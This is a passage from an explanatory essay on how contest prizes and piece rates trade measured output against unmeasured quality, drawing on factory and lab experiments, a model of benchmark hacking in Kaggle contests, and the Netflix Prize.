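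Even if the hospital's measure of performance on the second scanner were ten times as noisy as its measure on the first, equal weights would in principle still produce the ideal efforts, but the prize spread would have to rise to about 40. That is more than seven times the combined value of both teams' work, so the hospital could afford it only by charging the teams to compete. Lazear and Rosen interpret their prizes as a fair gamble over entry fees. Few research groups would accept such a gamble, and anyone who dislikes risk would want to be paid for taking it.

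Franckx and colleagues calculate that when the errors are all specific to individual entrants, a contest exposes them to π times the cost of risk they would bear under a piece rate producing the same efforts, so some piece rate is always better. A ranking removes errors common to all entrants, such as the effect of an unexpectedly difficult set of scans, so a contest is better if these errors are large enough. With one task, their variance must be more than 2.14 times that of the individual errors. With several tasks, it also matters whether the common errors move together across tasks. In Franckx and colleagues' example, people sell both sunglasses and umbrellas, and the weather pushes the two kinds of sales in opposite directions. This partly evens out their income under a piece rate, which makes a contest less useful to them.

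Franckx and colleagues also leave out any effect of one entrant's effort on the other's results. Under a piece rate, a team that shares its images from the second scanner loses only the time this takes. In a contest, sharing them may also help a rival beat it. IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work* cites a study in which Australian manufacturing workers helped their colleagues less when promotion decisions emphasized individual performance.

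## Experiments on whether rewarded output crowds out quality

A fair test of Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction needs a measure of quality that the employer does not have, because workers who want to keep their jobs avoid careless work that the employer can see. Open inspection by researchers would also make workers more careful. Hong and colleagues avoided both problems by inspecting factory work in secret.

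### A quantity bonus and secret inspections

The experiment covered 126 workers at five firms in the Chinese province of Fujian between 2009 and 2012. They did simple jobs such as packing alarms and clocks or fitting small parts into clock modules. The factories counted each worker's output, but they inspected at most 5 per cent of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones, so workers could be careless with almost no risk. During the experiment, hired inspectors checked every unit, out of the workers' sight or after hours, and noted who had made it. The workers did not know about these inspections or the experiment.

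A session usually lasted three days. After a day of ordinary work, a random half of the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The target was on average 24 per cent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay. The other workers received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The next day the two groups swapped. The table compares work under the bonus with work under the encouraging letter, using more than 2,200 hourly records.

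| Workers | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| On a flat hourly wage | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Already on piece rates | +3.7% | Not significant |

The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9 per cent over the first day without a significant change in defects. Workers could therefore speed up somewhat without becoming careless, and became careless only when extra units earned them money.

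The direction of the effect is better established than its size. The 72.4 per cent comes from a statistical model of the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so Hong and colleagues added a tiny number to every record. An hour that goes from no defects to one therefore counts for far more than an hour that goes from one to two. They report that changing the added number does not affect the result. The plain averages rose less, from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of all the defects that workers could have made, and this difference is only marginally significant (p = 0.06). These averages mix jobs with different defect rates, so they aren't an ideal guide either.

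The bonus may not have hurt the factories, since output rose even after Hong and colleagues subtracted the defects. In the unadjusted averages, the bonus added about 162 units and six to seven defects for every 1,000 units a worker used to make, in a job where only one thing can go wrong with each unit. Leaving aside the cost of the bonus, it would do net harm only if a defect cost more than about 25 times what a unit was worth. A badly packed clock is unlikely to cost that much, but a missed tumour could easily cost a hospital more than 25 times what a correct routine result is worth.

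Hong and colleagues suggest that the workers on piece rates hardly responded because they were already working close to their limit. According to the theory, such workers would also have given up some care before the experiment began, so even though defects did not rise further, their usual pay was not shown to be harmless. The comparison between the two groups is weaker than the rest of the study, since each factory had chosen its own pay system and the jobs differed. If Hong and colleagues' explanation is right, a new prize should change the work of salaried researchers more than that of teams already competing for reputation on the same score.

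### When quality holds up

Earlier studies had found little or no loss of quality, but in many of them the employer could observe the quality of the work. In Lazear's study of car windscreen fitters, for instance, workers who fitted a windscreen badly had to replace it at their own expense. Hossain and List found no loss when they offered a quantity bonus in one of the factories that Hong and colleagues later used, but managers could observe the quality of the tasks involved. Chetty, Saez and Sandor studied academics who review papers for a journal. When the journal paid them to meet a deadline, the quality of their advice to the editor, who knew their names, did not suffer, but their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter.

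An experiment reported in *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012) is harder to explain this way. The researchers hired temporary workers for two days to pack fundraising letters for a charity. In the main comparison, 35 workers received a flat wage of about $9 an hour, and 31 received about $8 an hour plus 20 cents per envelope, or roughly $10.60 an hour in all. Workers had to match letters with address labels, add the right enclosures and look up every address in a long list to prevent duplicates. Supervisors collected the envelopes every hour but the paperwork only at the end of the day, which suggested that nobody would examine it closely.

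Workers on the piece rate made fewer paperwork errors, 0.20 per envelope compared with 0.49 on the flat wage. They also made fewer serious errors, such as putting the wrong label on a letter, with about one in 300 envelopes compared with one in 30, although this difference was only marginally significant after adjustment for the workers' backgrounds and the day of work.

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues explain the result by what the workers inferred about their employer. An employer who pays by the envelope has to count the envelopes, and one who is good at counting may also be good at catching mistakes. Workers who reason this way will take the piece rate as a warning that their mistakes may be caught.

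In a laboratory test of this explanation, students playing managers and workers chose levels of effort from a table of payoffs. About a quarter of the managers could detect poor quality, and workers caught producing it were fined automatically. Those managers could also use a piece rate for free, while the others had to pay heavily for it. In some sessions the managers chose the pay scheme, so a piece rate was a strong sign that the manager could detect poor work. In others, everyone knew that a computer chose the scheme at random, so a piece rate gave workers no information about whether the manager could detect poor work.

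When the computer chose, average quality on a scale from 1 to 2 was 1.4 under flat pay and 1.2 under the piece rate, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict. When the managers chose, it was 1.3 under flat pay and 1.8 under the piece rate. These figures come from sessions in which participants kept the same role, but sessions with changing roles gave the same pattern. Beliefs about checking can therefore reverse the effect of a piece rate. The experiment is weaker evidence that the envelope packers held such beliefs, because its rules linked the ability to count with the ability to check, and a real worker would have to guess at that link.

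The piece-rate workers also earned more per hour, so they might have been careful out of gratitude. To test this, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues gave other workers a surprise flat wage of $18 an hour. Paperwork errors fell from 0.52 to 0.33 per envelope, but the difference was not significant after adjustment, and the other kinds of error barely changed. Since this raise was more than five times the extra pay under the piece rate, gratitude probably explains little of the original result.

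A more serious problem is that the piece rate did not raise output. Workers paid by the piece packed 13 envelopes an hour, while those on the flat wage packed 14. The piece rate apparently drew no extra effort into packing that could have crowded out care. The experiment shows that people can work carefully when paid by output, but it provides little evidence about what happens when such pay makes them work faster.

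Contest entrants also have less reason to suspect that their work will be checked in other ways, since rules like the hospital's specify the one test that decides the prize.

### Checking and paying for quality

For *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (2013), Heywood, Siebert and Wei set up an internship in Shenzhen in which 60 students typed survey answers into a computer. Another firm had already entered the same answers, so a program could find almost every mistake. A random draw assigned the students to a morning shift, in which managers checked the work of half the students each day, or an afternoon shift, in which they checked a tenth. Everyone received 50 yuan a day for the first seven working days of the experiment, then 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a manager checked their work.

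| Share of workers checked daily | Pay | Words typed per day | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Daily wage | 14,200 | 3.54% |
| 10% | Piece rate with fines | 15,900 | 3.69% |
| 50% | Daily wage | 11,300 | 3.54% |
| 50% | Piece rate with fines | 12,200 | 3.37% |

The new pay scheme raised output in both shifts, but errors rose under light checking and fell under close checking. The difference between these two changes was 0.32 percentage points and statistically significant. The fines that produced it were small. Lowering the error rate by one percentage point saved a worker 1.5 per cent of the day's pay if a manager checked, or an average of 0.75 per cent in the closely checked shift and 0.15 per cent in the other. The loss of quality under light checking was also small. The error rate rose by 4 per cent (from 3.54 to 3.69 per cent), while output rose by 12 per cent.

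Under the daily wage, the closely checked students typed 2,900 fewer words a day and were no more accurate. Heywood and colleagues take this as a sign that checking without money at stake discourages people. However, one shift worked in the morning and the other in the afternoon, which might account for some of the gap. The piece rate also always followed the daily wage, so practice may explain part of the rise in output.

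Students who found the work more meaningful typed more and made fewer errors. Each one-point increase in meaning, on a scale from 0 to 4, was associated with an error rate about 0.18 points lower, which is slightly more than the piece rate added to the error rate under light checking. This fits the idea that people who care about quality for its own sake start out doing better work, but some students may have found the job more meaningful because they were good at it.

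Rubin, Samek and Sheremeta (2016), in *Loss Aversion and the Quantity-Quality Tradeoff*, measured how much an employer has to pay for quality when it can be observed perfectly. They gave 287 participants at the University of Wisconsin–Madison five minutes to add up sets of five two-digit numbers. Everyone earned 10 cents for each sum attempted, right or wrong, and some groups also earned a bonus for each correct answer. The computer made participants wait five seconds before answering, so someone who typed in random numbers could get through 60 sums and earn $6. A participant who needs x seconds to get a sum right earns more by calculating than by guessing only if the bonus, in cents, satisfies

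bonus > 2x − 10

For someone who needs 30 seconds, it has to exceed 50 cents.

Participants attempted an average of 31 sums with no bonus, 24 with a 5-cent bonus, 17 or 18 with 25 or 50 cents, and between 13 and 14 with $1 or $3. Error rates fell as the bonus rose. The number of correct answers rose with bonuses up to 25 or 50 cents, but was no higher with $1 or $3. Participants with the two largest bonuses made fewer mistakes because they attempted fewer sums and took longer over each.

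The groups with the smallest bonuses are the most informative about the theory. With no bonus for correct answers, participants could earn the most by guessing 60 times, but they attempted about half that number, and 80 per cent took care over at least one sum. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people do some work without a reward. When correct answers earned 5 cents, participants slowed down considerably, even though Rubin and colleagues estimated that none of them could calculate fast enough to gain from it. Perhaps they inferred from the bonus what the experimenters wanted.

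People whose choices between lotteries showed a particular dislike of losing money attempted more sums and got fewer right, but only when the bonus was absent or small. Rubin and colleagues suggest that these people preferred the certain 10 cents to a bonus they might work for and not get. A modest reward for quality may therefore have less effect on cautious people than on others.

### Prizes for rank

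In all of these experiments, workers' pay did not depend on what others produced. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, included prizes for rank, but they studied false reporting, not neglect. They asked 158 Canadian students to make words from jumbled letters in seven one-minute rounds and report their own totals. One group earned 40 cents a word. Another earned $3.60 for each round in which they made at least nine words, and a third earned $3.60 for each round in which they finished in roughly the top 15 per cent of their group. The students handed in their workbooks and reports separately and without names, but the researchers could match the two because each workbook contained a unique set of letters.

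All three groups made about the same number of correct words. The students with a target claimed an average of 4.34 words too many over the seven rounds, compared with 1.52 under the piece rate and a similar 1.58 in the contest. Just over half of the students with a target exaggerated at least once, compared with about a third under the piece rate and in the contest.

Students with a target were more likely to cheat the closer they came to it. Someone who had made eight words knew that one false claim would earn $3.60. In the contest, nobody knew what total would be enough, and a false claim might take the prize from a fellow student. An entrant watching a public leaderboard knows roughly what score is needed, so such a contest may tempt people more, though Cadsby and colleagues did not test this. Their figures also come from just one session for each pay scheme, and a single student made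 38 of the 79 false claims under the piece rate.

Choudhary, Gabriel and Rickman (2020), in *Individual incentives and workers' contracts*, compared a contest with a piece rate among 72 fruit pickers in Pakistan. The pickers first worked for a fixed wage. Then, for two weeks, the three who picked the most each day also won prizes, the largest of which doubled their wage. For another two weeks, pickers earned a bonus instead of prizes for every kilogram above 600 a day. Average output per hour was 71 kilograms under the fixed wage, 90 with prizes and 94 with the bonus.

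The study cannot show whether the prizes made pickers careless, because its results cover only weight. All the fruit had to meet export standards, which set a minimum quality, and Choudhary and colleagues cite those standards as a reason to believe that quality requirements stayed the same throughout.

It does show who responds to a prize. Pickers on long-term contracts, who probably knew one another's abilities, picked 88 kilograms an hour with prizes and 104 with the bonus. The gap was widest at the low end of output and disappeared near the top, which suggests that weaker pickers gave up when they saw the same people winning. Some of the improvement could reflect practice, since the bonus always came after the prizes, but pickers hired only for the season did not improve in the same way. Similarly, in the software contests mentioned earlier, only the most skilled entrants performed better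 against more rivals.

The evidence on piece rates with hidden quality is fairly strong. Hong and colleagues observed the predicted loss in factories, Al-Ubaydli and colleagues reproduced it in the laboratory when workers could infer nothing about checking from the pay scheme, and the main exceptions have plausible explanations. The evidence on contests with hidden quality is much thinner. Rubin and colleagues mention related work by Bracha and Fershtman on how competition changes the mix of mental and manual effort. But neither Cadsby and colleagues nor Choudhary and colleagues measured a quality that didn't count toward the prize, and neither varied the size of the prize or the precision of the score. The prediction that a larger prize or a more exact score deepens neglect is therefore supported mainly by theory. A version of the Chinese factory experiment could test it by replacing the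 bonus with a prize for the day's most productive worker, varying the prize between groups, and keeping the inspections secret.

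## Steeper or flatter prizes: a model tested on Kaggle code

Kaggle's records provide some of the missing evidence on contests. *On Benchmark Hacking in ML Contests* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models how entrants divide their effort and compares the predictions with Kaggle data. The September revision, retitled *Performance Manipulation*, adds the effect of cheap AI labour. Qiu, Yu and Xu advise sponsors to make prizes steeper, which seems to contradict Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for weak incentives.

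### Creative and mechanistic work

In this model, an entrant can raise the score through creative or mechanistic work. Creative work means inventing a method or adapting one to the problem, and experts gain more from it. Mechanistic work means applying standard tools and trying different settings until the score improves, and everyone does it equally well. A typical example is a search over hyperparameters, the settings a programmer fixes before training a program. Qiu and colleagues assume that only creative work benefits the sponsor, because only its results carry over to other problems.

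Masaya Kawamata, who won a Kaggle contest on predicting heart disease, did both kinds of work. He used a type of neural network known for compressing images to derive new variables from a table of patients' ages, blood pressures and symptoms, which Qiu and colleagues class as creative. He also trained three off-the-shelf prediction programs and averaged results over 20 random starting points, which they class as mechanistic.

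Some of the labels are doubtful. Kawamata also split measurements into separate digits, which counts as creative. But the last digit of a blood pressure reading is unlikely to be closely related to the health of a heart, so if the trick helped, it probably did so through a quirk of the dataset. Averaging over random starts counts as mechanistic, yet it usually makes predictions steadier on new patients too.

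The assumption that mechanistic work has no lasting value is also too strong in one respect. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared the public rankings of more than a hundred Kaggle contests, which entrants could consult as they worked, with final rankings on data used only once. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting, so gains from repeated tuning seem mostly to hold up on fresh data of the same kind. The comparison does not show whether they hold up on a different kind of data, such as scans from the hospital's second machine.

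### How entrants choose

If a is creative effort and b is mechanistic effort, an entrant's expected score is

expected score = ν(a, θ) + ξ(b; γ)

where θ is the entrant's ability and γ is the power of the available AI tools. Ability makes creative effort more productive, and AI makes mechanistic effort more productive. The actual score also includes luck. The entrant's payoff is

payoff = prize + score − c(a + b)

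where the cost c depends only on total effort and rises faster as effort grows. The score appears in the payoff because a good result helps an entrant's career even without a prize.

Entrants know their own ability but not their rivals'. Each of them in effect chooses a score to aim for, given how people of every ability are likely to compete, and then finds the cheapest mix of work that reaches it. Qiu and colleagues prove that there is an equilibrium in which all entrants follow the same rule and abler entrants never aim lower than weaker ones. An entrant who does both kinds of work divides it so that

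M × (score from one more unit of a) = M × (score from one more unit of b) = marginal cost of effort

Here M is what one more point is worth to the entrant, including the better chance of a prize. A larger prize raises M equally on both sides, so it gives the entrant a reason to do more work in total but no direct reason to move from creative to mechanistic work.

In Qiu and colleagues' simplest example, the score is θa + γb and the cost is half the square of total effort, so each entrant does only the more productive kind of work. The table shows this example for a weak entrant with ability 0.5 and a strong one with ability 2. It uses the simplifying assumption that the prize raises the value of a point from 1 to 1.5 for both.

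| Prize | AI power γ | Weak entrant's effort | Weak entrant's score | Strong entrant's effort | Strong entrant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 1 | 1 mechanistic | 1 | 2 creative | 4 |
| Yes | 1 | 1.5 mechanistic | 1.5 | 3 creative | 6 |
| Yes | 3 | 4.5 mechanistic | 13.5 | 4.5 mechanistic | 13.5 |

### Manipulation without withdrawal

Qiu and colleagues call it performance manipulation when a contest makes an entrant do more mechanistic work than they would without a prize, but no more creative work. In the first two rows of the table, only the weak entrant does this. They find that, in general, entrants below a certain ability do only mechanistic work with or without a prize, and the prize makes them do more of it. Some entrants just above that level do creative work only because of the contest, and more able ones do more creative work than they would without it.

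The manipulation in this result consists of extra work that is useless to the sponsor, and no entrant does less creative work in response to the prize. The direct damage is therefore wasted effort and perhaps the wrong winner. This differs from the effort substitution in the Chinese factories, where workers took less care when a bonus rewarded speed.

The dividing line between weak and strong entrants depends on how quickly the returns to each kind of work diminish. Qiu and colleagues show this with other formulas for the score. If the returns to both kinds of work grow with the square root of effort, everyone responds to the prize by doing more of both, and nobody manipulates. The April version of the paper concluded from the same example that everybody did, which does not fit its own definition. If creative work soon stops raising the score but mechanistic work never does, fairly able entrants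 manipulate as well. With one such formula, an entrant of ability 2.7 does one unit of each kind of work without a prize. If the prize again raises the value of a point by half, the entrant does two units of mechanistic work but still one of creative work.

Data are needed to tell which formula fits a real contest. Searching for better settings normally brings smaller and smaller gains, which favours the main result. An entrant who can keep adding models to an average or buying computing time may be closer to the exception.

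### When AI makes scores uninformative

More entrants rely on mechanistic work as AI makes it more productive. Ability no longer affects what entrants can achieve if they do no creative work, so they all aim for the same score. Their ranking among themselves depends only on luck.

Qiu and colleagues prove that there are two thresholds for γ. Below the lower one, even the least able entrant gains more from a first unit of creative work than from a first unit of mechanistic work, so everyone does some creative work and expected scores rise with ability. Above the upper one, even the most able entrant would gain less from a first unit of creative work than from another unit of mechanistic work, even at the highest score anyone would aim for, so nobody does any creative work and all expected scores are equal. In the last row of the table, the strong entrant's creative effort has fallen from 3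 units to zero while both scores have risen, so a sponsor who looked only at the scores would think the contest had improved.

The prize may also motivate entrants more at this point. In Lazear and Rosen's two-entrant contest, an extra unit of effort is worth most when the rivals are level, and here AI makes them level. But the career benefit should shrink. Qiu and colleagues justify it by the market's ability to judge people from their scores, but an employer can't judge ability from a score that everyone can reach. They still keep the benefit fixed. If it disappeared, entrants would have less reason to do mechanistic work, though employers still couldn't tell from the ranking who was able.

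The result depends heavily on what AI does to mechanistic work. Qiu and colleagues assume that with powerful enough AI the next unit of such work is always highly productive, however much the entrant has already done. But if there is a best set of hyperparameters, AI may simply find it sooner, leaving creative work as the only way to get ahead. Suppose mechanistic work in the example could add at most one point, with a score of

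θa + 1 − e^(−γb)

With the prize in place, raising γ from 10 to 100 would increase the weak entrant's creative effort from 0.45 to 0.70 units and the strong entrant's from 2.84 to 2.96. The scores would still indicate which entrant was more able. The April version of the paper suggested that the rewards for creative work might rise as AI took over the mechanical tasks.

The assumption that AI helps only with mechanistic tasks is also questionable. Qiu and colleagues themselves mention AI agents built for machine learning, such as ML-Master and MLEvolve. If an agent could also devise new methods, the sponsor might get creative entries from everyone, but the scores would still indicate entrants' skill only if experts got more out of the agent than novices did. This would hardly matter to a hospital that just wants a good program, but it would matter to a company using the contest to recruit.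 Sponsors who want mechanistic work to stay difficult can try limiting the computing power that entrants may use.

### Why a bigger prize helps in one theory and hurts in the other

In Qiu and colleagues' model, creative effort raises the score, so a prize for the score encourages more of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model differs because the neglected effort does not affect the score. A stronger reward for the score therefore increases what people give up by spending effort on unscored work, without increasing what they gain from it.

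The hospital's contest involves both situations. A team that finds a better way to recognize diseased tissue may gain accuracy on both scanners, and a larger prize encourages that work. A team that collects images from other manufacturers' machines gains little or nothing on the 2,000 test scans. If Qiu and colleagues' model included such work as a third kind of effort, and the burden of effort still depended only on the total, this work would be like courtesy in the example of the homeowner's builder. The team would give it up once the other two kinds were rewarded enough. The case for steeper prizes therefore covers only valuable work that also raises the score.

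Qiu and colleagues' explanation for why a steeper prize reduces manipulation also depends on diminishing returns. A higher prize makes weak entrants aim for higher scores. Their mechanistic work yields less and less, until some of them can gain the next point with less effort by doing a little creative work. In the simple example, where returns never diminish, no prize would make the weak entrant switch to creative work.

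### What counts as a steeper prize

Qiu and colleagues call one list of prizes more skewed than another if the gap between each rank and the next is at least as large as the corresponding gap in the other list. In their example, prizes of 6, 4, 3 and 0 are more skewed than prizes of 6, 5, 4 and 3, because the gaps are 2, 1 and 3 in the first list and all 1 in the second.

Most sponsors mean something else by a steeper prize. The hospital would want to know whether to give the whole $100,000 to the winner or divide it into prizes of $50,000, $30,000 and $20,000. The single prize has a larger gap between first and second place, but the divided prize has a $20,000 gap between third and fourth, where the single prize has none. Neither is more skewed than the other by the definition, so the theorem does not apply. When last place earns nothing, as is normal on Kaggle, every prize in a more skewed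 list is at least as large. The advice then amounts to offering more money, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how a sponsor should weigh the cost.

Other theorists have studied how to divide a fixed purse, usually with only one kind of effort. According to *The effect of competition in contests* (2024), Fang, Noe and Strack found that when entrants are equally able and know it, concentrating the money on the top ranks reduces effort if each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, and increases it if each extra unit costs less. The 2024 paper itself studies entrants who differ in ability and are uncertain about their rivals, and it finds that a single prize is best if costs rise in proportion to effort or more slowly. Qiu and colleagues assume rising marginal costs, the case in which Fang and colleagues found that flatter prizes produce more effort. Fang and colleagues' best scheme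 for that case gives everyone except the last-placed entrant the same prize. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) finds that the best prizes become even more equal if entrants dislike losses enough.

The best prize structure also depends on how luck is distributed. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) reports a result by Drugov and Ryvkin about the hazard ratio of the luck in a score, which is the density of luck at a given level divided by the chance of exceeding that level. If the ratio rises with the level, as it does for normal noise, a single prize produces the most effort. If it falls, the sponsor should again reward everyone but the last. A falling ratio means that a few entrants get extremely lucky, so first place depends mainly on chance and effort makes more difference lower in the ranking.

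All these results concern which prize division produces the most effort on the score. If that effort displaces work the score doesn't measure, a sponsor may prefer a division that produces less of it. Steep prizes can also change the kind of entry people submit. *WOMAC* (2025), on the design of prediction contests, points out that luck and a single prize together make entrants care about their chance of winning rather than their score as such. An entrant who is slightly behind may then do better with a risky program than a dependable one. In Qiu and colleagues' model, entrants can raise their expected score but cannot choose how risky it is.

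Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran a field experiment in a large life sciences company's innovation contest. They randomly assigned entrants to compete for either a single prize or ten prizes that declined with rank, with the same total prize money. The single prize led to significantly more novel entries and did not reduce average output. Teams, as opposed to individuals, produced more under it. This supports steep prizes better than the theorem does. But people judged these entries and could reward novelty directly, whereas novelty raises the hospital's accuracy score only if it leads to more correct diagnoses.

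### What the Kaggle data show

For the September version, Qiu and colleagues collected about 1,500 public scripts from 28 Kaggle contests held between 2010 and 2021. They used a language model to identify the techniques in each script and classify them as creative or mechanistic, and people checked the classification.

The scripts of high-ability entrants contained an average of 1.87 creative techniques, more than twice the average of 0.85 for the others. Adjusting for differences between contests reduces the gap to 0.41 techniques on a base of 0.91, or about 45 per cent, which is why the paper describes the difference both as twofold and as 50 per cent. The smaller figure is the better guide to how people behave in the same contest. Much of the raw gap apparently arises because able entrants are more common in contests where everyone uses more creative techniques.

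The April version used a larger sample, with 26 contests averaging about 1,800 entrants and nearly 770,000 submissions in total, but measured ability less directly. It used Kaggle's five-level rating of the scripts people share, which depends on other users' votes and not on contest results. Within the same contest, entrants at the four higher levels had final scores 3.6, 6.4, 7.4 and 8.8 points above those at the lowest level. This fits the prediction that expected scores rise with ability, though almost any theory of contests would predict the same.

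The April version measured effort by whether an entrant's scores rose steadily over the contest, on the theory that creative work raises scores steadily and trial and error does so erratically. More able entrants showed stronger upward trends. But a patient search through settings can also raise scores steadily, and the test statistic tends to grow with the number of submissions, so it may partly measure persistence. Counting the techniques used in the code is more direct.

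The September version does not test the claim about steeper prizes. The April version did, but its test cannot support the claim. Kaggle's data did not show how each contest's prize money was divided, so Qiu and colleagues treated a contest as skewed if it had three prizes or fewer. They reported that final scores were 36 to 40 points higher in skewed contests, depending on ability, which is implausible because most scores lie between 60 and 95.

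The likely cause is a flaw in the regression. It gives each contest its own baseline, to allow for easy and hard tasks, and that baseline absorbs everything the contest's entrants have in common, including the prizes. The overall size of the estimates then depends on which contests' baselines the software leaves out. Only the differences between ability levels are informative, and these are mixed. Compared with the lowest ability level, having few prizes was associated with a larger increase in the measure of creative work at the second, third and fourth levels, but a smaller increase at the top level. The increase associated with a larger purse shrank as ability rose, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that bigger rewards make able people more creative.

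Even the comparison of scripts does not show that anyone manipulated the measure. Qiu and colleagues define manipulation as a change from what the same entrant would have done without a prize, and everyone in the data was competing. Less able people might use few creative techniques in any setting.

The sample of scripts is also small and self-selected. It averages 54 scripts per contest, or about 3 per cent of entrants if these contests were as large as those in the April sample. Entrants who expect to win have a reason to keep their best ideas private, and those who publish may choose scripts that look clever. Counting techniques is also a rough measure of effort, since an idea that took a month counts the same as one that took an afternoon.

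The newest part of the theory, on cheap AI labour, remains untested because all the contests predate current AI systems. A repeat study with recent contests could test whether scores are now a weaker indicator of entrants' ability than they were in 2021. It would need a measure of ability from before entrants had AI tools, because votes for scripts written with AI help may no longer reflect their authors' ability.

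## What winning machine-learning entries have lacked

Public code shows how Kaggle entrants worked, but not whether the sponsors could use what they paid for. Finding that out requires either a sponsor's account of what happened to the winning entry or researchers' evaluations of high-scoring entries by a standard the score left out. The Netflix Prize is the best-documented example of a sponsor's account, and recent studies of AI-written software provide such evaluations.

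### What Netflix did with its winners

In October 2006 Netflix, which then mainly rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to the first team to predict its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, describe the data: about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, by some 480,000 customers. Teams had to predict another 2.8 million ratings that Netflix kept back. The proxy score was the root mean squared error,

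RMSE = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

which counts one error of two stars as heavily as four errors of one star. Cinematch had an RMSE of 0.9525 and the target was 0.8572, so $1 million depended on an improvement of less than a tenth of a star.

BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, a merger of three teams, reached a score of 0.8567 in July 2009. A rival team matched it to four decimal places 20 minutes later but won nothing, because the rules broke ties in favor of the earlier submission.

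Netflix had already adopted the two algorithms it wanted from the entry that won the first interim prize. *Big & Personal*, Amatriain's 2013 account from inside the company, explains that the winners reported more than 2,000 hours of work on a combination of 107 algorithms, of which these two were the best. One was matrix factorization, which describes each customer and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the lists match. The other was a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network. The table uses scores on the half of the hidden ratings that supplied the public leaderboard, where Cinematch scored 0.9514.

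| Program | Sets of predictions combined | RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 1 | 0.8914 | 6.3% |
| The two algorithms Netflix adopted | 2 | 0.88 | 7.5% |
| First interim prize, 2007 | 107 | 0.871 | 8.4% |
| Grand Prize, 2009 | About 800 | 0.8554 | 10.1% |

Two algorithms provided about three-quarters of the final improvement. Even these needed more work before Netflix could use them. They could handle the contest's 100 million ratings but not the company's 5 billion, and they could not adapt as customers added new ones. The contest had given teams no reason to deal with either problem. Netflix could fix both problems in two algorithms, but fixing them in several hundred would have taken far more work. According to Amatriain, the company tested some of the new methods in the final entry and found that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the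 engineering effort" of using them.

The winning entry for the Netflix Prize was a weighted sum of about 800 sets of predictions. Töscher, Jahrer and Bell (2009), in *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, report that 18 of them would have been enough to pass the 10 per cent mark on the leaderboard. But 11 of those 18 were themselves blends of other predictions, so the figure understates the entry's complexity. Some of the team's blends drew on 454 sets.

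The team also stopped trying to make each component as accurate as possible. A component helped the blend most if it made different mistakes from the others, so Töscher and colleagues trained some models past the point where they predicted best on their own. This was the right decision for the contest because it lowered the blend's error, but it made those models less useful to a company that might want to use only one.

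The score could also improve without better recommendations. Koren (2009), in *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize*, describes a model that accounted for how generously each customer rated and how well liked each film was, but not for which customers liked which films. When his team added the number of films the customer had rated that day, the model's RMSE fell from 0.9555 to 0.9278, well below Cinematch's. Koren suspects that people who rate many films in one sitting do so from memory, and so pick films they remember loving or hating. The count therefore helps predict a rating but is little help in choosing a film to recommend, and Koren notes that such a model cannot make personalized recommendations on its own. Most of the gain disappeared when the team added the count to models that included personal tastes, but he argues that removing effects like this one makes those tastes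 easier to detect.

Netflix's needs had also changed as customers moved from DVDs to streaming, which let the company see what they watched and when they stopped watching. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) estimate in *The Netflix Recommender System* that a typical member loses interest after browsing for 60 to 90 seconds and looking at 10 to 20 titles. The system therefore needs to include an appealing title among those few, but the contest gave equal weight to every rating it withheld. Netflix now compares versions of its system by randomly assigning members to them and measuring how many keep their subscriptions. In 2015 it still used the contest's algorithms to predict star ratings, but the predicted rating had become one of several facts it might display beside a film.

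Netflix's change of business makes the Netflix Prize a less clear example of neglect than people often assume. A simpler winning entry would have been easier to install, but it would still have solved a problem that mattered less than it had in 2006. When Netflix awarded the prize, it said that the 10.06 per cent improvement meant twice as much customer satisfaction with recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009). That claim is hard to reconcile with leaving most of the winning blend unused, unless most of the satisfaction came from the algorithms Netflix had adopted two years earlier.

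### Scores that hold up on more of the same data

The winning entry for the Netflix Prize showed little sign of overfitting. It improved on Cinematch, Netflix's own system, by 10.09 per cent on the leaderboard ratings, against which teams had checked their scores for almost three years, and by 10.06 per cent on the ratings that decided the prize.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in 120 Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from ImageNet, a benchmark for recognizing objects in photographs. Researchers had reused its test images for years, yet when others collected new ones, the models ranked in nearly the same order.

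One explanation is the size of the tests. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) notes that machine-learning tests typically have at least 10,000 cases, so luck has little effect on scores. Another is the number of possible labels. According to research reviewed in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a test is harder to exploit by repeated use when each case has many possible labels. The hospital's contest lacks both protections, with 2,000 scans and only two labels.

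Repeated tuning can also do harm. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that about 40 per cent of automatic searches for good settings ended with settings that performed worse on separate data than ones the search had already found.

The Kaggle comparison also did not test entries on other kinds of data. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* points out that the fresh test sets had the same distribution as the old ones. A program that had learned the quirks of the hospital's first scanner would still do well on fresh scans from it. If overfitting to the test is rare, a winner that disappoints an honest sponsor has more likely failed at something the test never covered.

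### Medical images and the choice of metric

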